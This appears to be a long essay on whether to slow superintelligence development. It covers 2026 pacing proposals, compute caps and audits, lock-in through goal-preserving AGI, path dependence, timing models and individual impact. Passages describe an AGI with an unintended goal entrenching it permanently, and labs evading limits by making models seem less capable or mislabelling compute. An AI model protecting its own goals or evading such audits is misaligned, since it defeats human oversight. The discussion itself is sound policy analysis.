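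Drago complained that no evidence could count against a claim with so many exceptions. That is slightly unfair, because the rule would fail if people refused for a long time to build something that met all its conditions. But it is hard to tell whether a technology that nobody built would have met them. Everyone saw in 1945 what nuclear weapons could do, but no army has used modern biological weapons in a major war, so their military value is still a matter of opinion. Some scientists who ran American trials in the 1960s thought such weapons could kill over as wide an area as a nuclear bomb. If they were right, the American decision to give them up is close to a counterexample, though a defender of the rule could still say that nuclear weapons were a substitute.

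Maas describes how, when a state gives up a promising technology, people later assume that it was never viable, because otherwise the state would have raced for it. Anyone who reasons this way will never find a case of a state giving up a viable technology. The opposite mistake is to assume that every abandoned project was a tempting one that somebody gave up on principle.

A fairer test would grade technologies before checking what became of them. Historians could list those that military planners in 1950 expected to be decisive, grade each on its speed, likely gain and substitutes using only documents from the time, and then check which ones anyone built. Neither Maas nor Barnett and colleagues did this, and both sides chose many of their cases by how they turned out.

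Suppose people had considered 100 technologies with overwhelming advantages and refused 20. Someone who looked only at the technologies now in use would find the other 80 and conclude that refusal never happens. Someone who collected abandoned projects might find the 20 refusals mixed with 140 ideas that were never worth pursuing. Neither could work out from what they found that people had refused one in five of the technologies with overwhelming advantages.

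Maas suspects that his survey undercounts, because many abandoned projects left no public record. That is probably true, but closer study may also remove a lot of his 160 candidates. He does not think the history makes restraint on AI likely. States and companies found it easier to drop a technology when it needed years of work before any profitable use, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it, and several compete. Of the three conditions, only public dislike has grown since he wrote, judging by recent polls.

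### Six weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 people inside the AI industry began to ask for restraint. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They agreed with Vinge that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they took this as a reason to find ways of slowing down together. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

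At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

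Anthropic's delay is small, but the company did give up part of its position in a race, which does not fit the simplest version of the argument from competition. Amodei still opposes a pause. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he expects great benefits from AI. He thinks the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, and hopes that companies known for being careful will attract the best staff and push others to copy them.

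The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic delaying a pretraining run from November to January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The model simulates the feedback between AI and AI research, and the delay interrupts only part of it. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas with existing models, and the January run can use whatever they have discovered since November. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model.

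A calculation much cruder than the project's model shows how the setback can be only a few days. If the new AI model would make research 6 per cent faster than the old one, getting it 42 days late sets the work back by about 2.4 days. If it would double the speed of research, the setback is three weeks. The setback depends on how much each new model helps, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. Lifland thinks the project's model underestimates the delay slightly. The delay could be much longer if a dangerous capability needed this particular pretraining run and the company could not make up the lost time.

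Amodei proposed another measure that has more effect relative to its length. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The effects add up because the wait applies to every new model. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is not longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. A stricter proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would limit the share of a company's computing power that it may spend on making AI more capable.

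| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining put off once, by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

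All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or people using its model, so they could all be wrong in the same way. Still, they suggest that what a company stops doing matters more than how long it stops. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capability research takes 64 per cent of a company's computing power. Cutting that share by about three-quarters, to 15 per cent, would slow both the research and the next model.

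### What a joint delay would do

Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on 1 June and its nearest rival would reach it on 1 July. If a measure delays only Anthropic by six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives only a month later than it would have. If it delays both companies by six weeks, the capability arrives six weeks later and the companies stay in the same order.

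In a joint delay, therefore, each company gives up less by holding back, and no rival can cancel out the effect. But if every company put off pretraining for six weeks and continued its other research, the resulting delay would still be only days, by the reasoning behind Lifland's estimate. To gain six weeks, they would have to stop the research too. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants a complete stop, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

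American companies could slow down together without losing all of their lead over China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones, so a slowdown would leave them with less advanced models to learn from and fewer good methods to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which it would keep during a slowdown. This helps for a delay of months, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States probably could not wait that long without an agreement with China.

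Any joint delay also needs a way to catch cheats, which the treaty on biological weapons lacked. Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest on their proposal's website that companies log every job their chips run and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They admit the basic version would not stop a determined cheat, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Companies might still mislabel capability research as safety work, or rent chips elsewhere.

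### Shared limits and American law

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a joint approach. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as confidence in safety improves, and that OpenAI has not decided what the first threshold is or how to pass it. OpenAI also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite some competitive disadvantage.

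One suggested measure is perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports limiting perplexity but prefers other limits. A company could get around the limit by making a model look worse at predicting text than it is. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would treat every Z in the test as impossible, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

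Larsen and colleagues also worry about what would happen when a limit ended. Researchers would keep finding better methods that they could not yet use at full scale, and a company that broke the limit could then catch up very quickly. Even so, Larsen and colleagues think the time gained would probably be worth it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but warned that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

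The American government has so far asked for less than this. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but the companies have not promised to slow down.

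Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, none of which is law. In December, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that requirement alone would not stop the company from using the model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it early in 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects machines to have taken over AI research before then.

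A California bill would take effect sooner, in April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to frontier AI research, and make them wait before using a new model for that research. It would apply to developers that spend more than a billion dollars a year on such work and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Several of the leading American companies have their headquarters in California, so a state law could cover much of the American frontier, but it would not bind companies in China.

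## Whether early choices outlast the transition

Vinge thought that people could set the initial conditions of the Singularity, but initial conditions do not always have lasting effects. The outcome could be the same whatever people choose early on, just as a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Alternatively, a small early choice could permanently change the outcome, whether or not anyone could predict how.

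If the future is like the bowl, neglecting the Singularity affects only when people reach the final state and how much they suffer on the way. If it is like the pinball machine, either neglect or attention may completely change the distant future, and nobody has grounds for expecting one to turn out better than the other. Neglect has a foreseeable lasting effect only if the future is like the roof, with a few stable outcomes and some way to tell which one an action makes more likely.

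### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom (1997), in *Attractors and Values*, gave more exact versions of the bowl and the roof. Under one form of what he called the convergence thesis, all the civilisations that people could turn theirs into will share a similar fate, leaving those people "powerless to change the world in the long run". He added that whether this is true depends on which people are meant. All living humans together could create a society without crime if they chose to, but two of them could not.

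He proposed instead that the future contains "tracks", courses of development that a civilisation is unlikely to leave without outside intervention. He illustrated this with a story he admitted was somewhat ludicrous. Every civilisation like ours produces one of two zealous religions, A or B, with about equal probability. Whichever appears takes over the Earth, using drugs and electrodes to keep its believers and win converts. It then fills the universe with giant centrifuges inscribed with praise of its own god. The details vary, but every civilisation ends up in one of two states.

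The track hypothesis is that our own future contains one or a few such tracks. Bostrom sketched an argument for it.

1. Better technology and greater understanding will make people more able to shape the world to their desires.
2. People will also be able to reshape their desires to suit deeper ones. Someone who plays golf only for fun would give it up for a harmless device that provided more fun.
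3. If influential people hold only a few basic values, there are only a few states that the world is likely to end in.
4. If most routes towards those states are fairly steady, a civilisation that has started towards one will probably arrive.

His candidates for the basic values included pleasure, religious and other deep experiences, reproduction, practical power, and whatever people today would on average want to want. He also listed annihilation, which few people want but which is very stable.

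In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom applied the hypothesis to superintelligence. The machine's creators would give it values, and its technology would let it rearrange everything within reach to suit those values. People could therefore predict much about the far future by working out who was likely to build the machine and what they cared about.

The third step is the weakest. People value many things and weigh them differently, so a world run on compromise could settle into any of a vast number of mixtures of values. Many people also say they would refuse a machine that gave them only pleasure. But the number of tracks matters less than whether a civilisation stays on the one it takes. Bostrom also assumed that the first superintelligence would have the values its creators intended unless they made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a mistake is almost certain with present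 methods, in which case the superintelligence would follow a track that nobody chose.

Bostrom's comment also addressed the pinball machine. He objected to making unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity, because then nobody would have a reason to steer. He thought some things were predictable, for instance that a superintelligence would spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light. That prediction doesn't help people choose what to do, because he expected it of nearly any superintelligence. To steer, people need only a rough idea of which actions make a good outcome more likely.

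### An urn and a railway

A process is path dependent if early events, even small ones, affect where it ends. The usual illustration is an urn containing one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls swings about at first and then settles. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so the average over many urns is 50 per cent.

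Adding one red ball before the first draw raises that average to 67 per cent. Adding one when the urn already holds 1,000 balls of each colour raises it only to 50.02 per cent, and reaching 67 per cent would then take 1,000 extra red balls. This is because a draw does not change the expected share. If *r* of the *n* balls are red, the expected number of red balls after one more draw is *r* + *r*/*n*, and dividing this by *n* + 1 gives *r*/*n* again. The expected final share therefore equals the current share.

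Under a different rule, the person who draws a ball adds one of the other colour. The share of each colour then returns to half no matter what the urn held at the start, so an extra ball makes no lasting difference. The disagreement about early choices is over which rule applies to them.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how a market can behave like the first urn, or even more extremely. Buyers prefer different technologies, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. If chance gives one an early lead, it may improve so much that even people who would have preferred the other choose it. The economy can then get stuck with the worse technology, and ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change that. In an earlier draft, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur wrote that small events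 "are not always averaged away".

Railway gauges are a standard example of early choices that last. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history website EH.net, explains that a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. But in 1886 railways in the American South moved a rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days so that their trains could run on northern lines. An arrangement can look permanent until people have enough reason to change it and somebody to organise the work. If early choices about superintelligence are to matter for thousands of years, something has to stop later generations from changing them.

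### What could make values permanent

Societies have kept changing so far because rulers die, children reject their parents' beliefs, and inventions and invasions upset whatever is left. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature need not be constant, so a society could lock itself into an endless cycle of boom and bust.

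*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises their main case, in which a government without rivals wants to preserve a constitution for ever.

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts this AGI in charge of the army and police, or builds military and police machines that obey the constitution.
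3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means. Two rival governments could preserve a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's machines would uphold it.

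MacAskill adds several other ways early choices could last. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have lived on indefinitely and filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might design citizens who approved of them, and then wouldn't need to spy on anyone. Zealots might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could keep them. Once people had invented nearly everything they ever would, new technology would stop upsetting the established order.

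A government does not need all this at the outset. If it can hold power for 10 years, it may use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works again depends on the hazard rate, here the chance of losing power in each period. If that chance is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10 per cent, the government will eventually lose power, but it has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, which together cover more than 10,000 years.

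MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. The figure is his own judgement. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, but he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

One objection is that almost nothing in history has lasted this way. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. The analogy shows that past change doesn't prove change will continue, but it gives no reason to think history will settle as the ball does. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century ever, concedes in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, that his discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy" and has no in-depth technical report behind it.

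The argument also depends on a government being able to make an AGI reliably hold a chosen goal, which nobody can yet do. But an AGI with an unintended goal could protect that goal by the same methods, so failure to control the goal would change whose values last without making them less permanent.

A more serious difficulty is that Vinge's case for the Singularity depends on rivals who keep racing, while lock-in requires the rivalry to end, or at least to stop changing who holds power. Both could be true if the race produces one winner, or two sides that can each defend themselves completely. If the rivalry never ends, the future may turn out the same whatever the early choices were. The minds that multiply fastest would crowd out the rest, as Bostrom feared in 2002, and it would hardly matter who had built the first of them.

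Most people accept that human extinction would have permanent effects, but MacAskill argues that another civilisation might take humanity's place. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. An AI that killed everyone would probably also build a civilisation. Preventing extinction would then mainly determine who occupies this region. People who are sure that humans should occupy it are already comparing possible civilisations by how good they are, so they cannot consistently call such comparisons hopeless.

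Permanence is not good in itself. If a European government of 1700 had locked in its values, slavery might still be legal. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the best possible future is a very narrow target that humanity may well miss. On that view, fixing even fairly decent values too early could do great harm, because people would lose the chance to find better ones.

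### Sooner or better

Clemmensen gave some reasons for wanting the Singularity sooner and others for wanting it to go well. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a way to compare the two. He draws a curve, *v*(*t*), for the value that humanity achieves in each year, from now until its end at time *τ*. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

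Value here could mean happiness minus suffering, or could include things like knowledge and art. Ord gives distant years the same weight as the present one.

Bringing all progress forward by a short time *δt* shifts the curve to the left. If something beyond human control, such as an asteroid, fixes the end date, humanity skips a period at today's level, *v*₀, and gains one at the final level, *v*_τ, so the benefit is about (*v*_τ − *v*₀)*δt*. But progress may also bring the end forward. Ord's example is a powerful technology that leads to extinction soon after its discovery. Humanity then loses a period at today's level and gains nothing, so the change is about −*v*₀*δt*. Neither result depends on how long the future lasts. By contrast, the value of making every future year better by some proportion grows with the length of the future.

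The table uses invented figures to show the difference in scale. The present year is worth 1 unit, the average later year and the final year are each worth 10, and humanity lasts a million years if it survives the present dangers. Only the last row includes the chance that it does not survive.

| Change | Effect on the value of the future |
|---|---|
| Everything comes a year sooner, except the end | +9 |
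| Everything comes a year sooner, including the end | −1 |
| Everything runs 1 per cent faster for ever, including the approach of the end | About −99,000 |
| Every future year is 1 per cent better | +100,000 |
| The chance of survival rises by one percentage point | +100,000 |

Ord also thinks advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive, so a realistic effort would advance it by something more like days.

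For any supposedly permanent improvement, he asks whether it would have happened later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Likewise, if superintelligence is coming regardless, hastening it gains some time at most. Improving its character could make every later year better, but only if nobody would have made the same improvement afterwards. Lock-in could satisfy that condition, because an improvement made before values become fixed would last, and nobody could make it afterwards.

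In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord says that we know very little about whether progress brings humanity's end closer, and that this undermines the usual case for speeding it up. He suggests either working out how the two are connected or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, as in Bostrom's differential technological development.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should put safety ahead of speed. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay means that a vast number of people never live. But galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause last for years or decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, since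 1 per cent of even one billion years is 10 million.

At that exchange rate, a 50-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than five millionths of a percentage point. A pause could also raise the risk by that much, by leaving people exposed for longer to war or engineered disease, and would then be a mistake. So for a utilitarian, the date matters almost entirely because of its effect on existential risk.

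### The interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which date would be best for people who already exist. This is closer to how most people make decisions, since they don't think about possible lives in other galaxies. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to a dangerous operation for a patient with heart disease. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because people will go on dying of disease and old age.

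His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If building it at once had a probability *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining life would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97 per cent.

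The result depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds. If it added only 20, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. People also don't judge such gambles by the average number of years. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he allows for this caution, the best delays become somewhat longer, but the general pattern stays the same.

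Developers also choose when to build superintelligence, and waiting gives researchers time to make it safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of disaster. Bostrom's formula implies that people now alive do best if developers go ahead when the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19 per cent.

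Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would reason the same way but count different dangers. If other threats have a yearly chance *b* of ending humanity, the best moment comes when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *r*). With *b* at 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 0.9 per cent. The length of the wait differs greatly between these thresholds.

| Risk of disaster if built today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
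|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

The long waits depend on *b*, the figure for other dangers, which is a guess. If *b* were 1 per cent, the wait of 29 years would shrink to about 8. An earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), suggested that a risk of a few per cent could easily be worth taking even from humanity's point of view, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

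Much of the disagreement over delay is about whose interests count, which better forecasts would not settle. Interests also differ among people now alive. An early date suits the old, the sick and the poor, who have less time to wait or less to lose, while the young and comfortable can more easily wait. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier date. He expects old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents to roughly cancel out.

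Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before putting it fully to use, because researchers can learn far more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. MIRI's treaty would stop the work long before developers had such a system. Bostrom's advice assumes that people could safely hold and study the machine while they decided what to do with it. Vinge's story of the quick-thinking prisoner was meant to cast doubt on that assumption.

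In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. When he posted the paper online, he explained that he had set aside the question of what would minimise existential risk, and that this and other factors would matter to an overall verdict. This omission matters a great deal to anyone using the paper to decide when superintelligence should arrive, for reasons Bostrom gave in his own 2003 work.

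### Not knowing which push helps

Someone who is sure that early choices last, and sure whose interests count, still has to work out which choices would be good. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) offers MacAskill's suggestions, but only as potential actions that he has not examined deeply.

The same act can have opposite effects. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. It might exempt the armed forces and so move the work into secret military projects. It might also never end, since the people who decide when it ends will usually be neither very old nor very sick, and each new group may prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, but a supporter of a pause has to believe that together they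 matter less than the time gained.

The urn shows how such doubt reduces the value of acting early. Suppose a person wants the final share of red to be as high as possible but isn't sure which balls are red. Adding a ball at the very start, with a 55 per cent chance of choosing the right colour, raises the expected share by 1.7 percentage points. Waiting until there are 10 balls of each colour, and using the time to become 95 per cent sure, raises it by 2.1 points. Waiting until there are 100 of each, and becoming certain, raises it by only 0.25 points. Some study before acting is therefore worthwhile, but too much is worse than acting at the start on a guess only slightly better than chance. In reality, nobody knows how close the world is to lock-in, so nobody knows how many balls are already in the urn.

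One response is to oppose anything permanent until people know more. This is attractive because nobody has to know yet which future is best. But it works only if others also hold back. As MacAskill points out, a supporter of liberal democracy who declines to lock it in risks fascists later locking in something else. People who want to leave the decision to a wiser generation may therefore need rules that stop anyone from making it early, and those rules would have to be fairly hard to change.

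## What one person's neglect can change

Someone could accept that early choices have lasting effects, and even know which ones would be good, but still think those choices belong to other people. This person reasons that the Singularity will happen anyway, so there is no need to do anything about it. People were reasoning this way more than two thousand years before anyone thought of a superhuman machine.

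### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Cicero used the example of a sick person in his dialogue *De Fato* ("On Fate", 44 BC, translated by H. Rackham in 1942).

1. Either it is fated that you will recover from this illness, or it is fated that you will not.
2. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
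3. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero added that one can make the argument without the word "fate" and reach the same conclusion by saying instead that "You will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

The second and third steps are mistaken. Even if a patient will recover, he may recover only because someone calls the doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus made this point in the third century BC, although the Stoics believed that everything happens by fate. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, that is a simple fact, and he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, that is a complex fact, and nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman",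 because fate includes both events. In the same way, calling the doctor may be as much a part of the patient's fate as recovering.

If the Singularity is coming, its arrival depends on what people do, as Milo's match did. Vinge argues from competition that people will build superhuman machines, so his argument can't also imply that the machines will arrive if nobody builds them. A good Singularity may also depend on people's work, so someone who stops working towards one because they hear it will go well may be removing part of what would have made that prediction true.

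Chrysippus's reply shows that an outcome can depend on an action, but not that it depends on yours. A patient with a cold, for example, gets better with or without a doctor. Burkhead had asked, in effect, whether the Singularity is like the cold. That is a question about causes, and no general argument about fate can settle it. The Idle Argument applies equally to everything, so it would also have defeated Burkhead's own alternative of spending time on things that do depend on what one does.

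Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, wanted a more careful argument. He reasoned that if everything has earlier causes, everything is necessary and nothing is in our power. Since something clearly is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Philosophers still debate this, and *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one ancient version of the Idle Argument does succeed against the Stoics. But people who call the Singularity inevitable rarely rely on universal fate. They mean that it will come, though a wedding or a bridge might not, so they need reasons that apply to technology in particular.

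### Each person and everyone

Those reasons often support only the claim that no single person can stop the Singularity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed someone who would otherwise have lived.

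The same thing can happen with larger numbers. Suppose any 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies could build a superintelligence. If one person resigns, 4,999 remain and the work continues, so the Singularity will happen whatever any particular employee does. But if 4,001 resign, only 999 remain and the work stops, even though each of the 4,001 would have been right to say beforehand that resigning alone would change nothing.

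Companies would try to hire replacements. If another 20,000 people could learn to do the work, making a total of 25,000, then 24,001 of them would have to refuse. This makes joint refusal much harder without a law, but the fact that no one person could stop the work still wouldn't show that all of them together couldn't.

It also does not follow that any one employee should resign tomorrow. The effect of everyone acting together is a poor guide to the effect of one person acting alone. An employee might do more by promising to stop if 4,000 others promise the same. This requires little sacrifice unless enough people join, and it gives each of them a reason to think that joining matters.

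### A rough estimate

An individual's effect is easier to judge with some numbers, though the ones here are invented. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people working on a good outcome adds 5 percentage points to the chance of getting one. If *N* people already do this work, one more adds

5 × log₂((*N* + 1)/*N*)

percentage points, which is roughly 7.2/*N*. The last column of the table assumes that a bad outcome would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive and that a good one would kill nobody.

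| People already working on it | One more person adds | As odds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007 points | 1 in 14,000 | 590,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 points | 1 in 140,000 | 59,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.00007 points | 1 in 1.4 million | 5,900 |

"Expected" means an average over the possibilities. The person will almost certainly save nobody, and has a very small chance of saving everyone.

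How much this matters depends on whom the person cares about. Someone with 40 years left who cares only about their own survival would gain only about one day of expected life by becoming the 1,001st worker. Even if a good outcome brought the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom considered, the gain would be only about five weeks. On these figures, a purely selfish person would be right to choose another career, but someone who values other people's lives as much as their own would find it hard to find anything better to do.

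The effect also shrinks as more people join. The same effort achieves a hundred times as much among 1,000 people as among 100,000. If returns diminish in this way, other people's neglect of the subject is a reason to work on it rather than to neglect it too. But returns might not diminish like this, because some projects need many people before they achieve anything, and then the first few may waste their time.

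Doubt about whether anyone can influence the outcome lowers the estimate but does not reduce it to zero. If a person is 90 per cent sure that the outcome is already settled, the expected effect falls to a tenth. It falls to a tenth again if the person has only a 55 per cent chance of pushing in the right direction and would do equal harm by pushing in the wrong one, because 45 harmful pushes in every 100 cancel 45 of the 55 helpful ones. With both discounts, the 1,001st worker still saves 5,900 lives on average. Someone with an exactly even chance of being right saves none on average, however important the subject is.

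The first number is the weakest, because nobody has measured how much a doubling adds. It could be a thousandth of what the table assumes. The estimate can't show that a given person ought to work on the Singularity, but it does show that "my share is tiny" is not enough to prove the opposite, because the share has to be compared with what is at stake and with what else the person could do.

### Who would do it otherwise

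The table also assumes that each new person adds to the total, but some only take a place that someone else would have filled. In Parfit's example, a hundred men are trapped in a flooded mine. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten others by yourself. A fifth person is ready to take your place. If you divide the hundred lives among the four rescuers, you seem to save 25 by staying, which is more than ten. But the miners will live whether you stay or go, so you should go and save the ten.

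How much a person adds by taking a job depends partly on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose a research group can pay for one post, and the best applicant would do it 10 per cent better than the next. If the best applicant takes the post and the runner-up leaves the field, the best applicant adds about a tenth of what the post achieves. If the runner-up instead finds other useful work on the same problem, the field gains almost a whole extra person.

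Engineers who build more powerful AI can use the same reasoning to excuse themselves, saying that somebody else would do the job if they didn't. The evidence on multiple discovery gives them some support. But engineers who reject blame for the harm on these grounds can't take credit for benefits such as cures. Barnett and colleagues' appeal for recruits makes sense only if engineers are not fully replaceable.

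The best AI researchers are probably not easy to replace. No company would offer one a billion dollars if someone equally good were readily available. Even an ordinary replacement takes months to find and may come from another AI company, which then has a vacancy to fill. A resignation can therefore slow the work slightly without stopping it.

Replaceability is a much worse excuse for neglect. When people tell themselves that someone else will deal with a problem, often nobody has agreed to. If ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of acting, the chance that nobody acts is about 35 per cent. In Parfit's mine example, you may leave because you know that the fifth rescuer is there, and you would not have that reason if you had only assumed it.

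### Small chances and small effects

Some contributions change nothing unless they bring a total to a threshold. Suppose that a company will delay a dangerous model if at least 1,000 employees sign a petition, and that the delay would cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point. An employee who thinks the number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,999 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the decisive signer, so signing cuts the risk by 0.0005 percentage points on average. If the employee knows that only 50 others will sign, signing has no effect on the risk unless it persuades more people to join.

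Parfit warned against treating such small chances as zero. He pointed out that each of a nuclear reactor's many components might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. Engineers who ignored every chance that small would soon have a catastrophe, because across many reactors they would run the risk a million times. He thought that even a tiny chance of causing or preventing harm can matter when the possible harm is very large.

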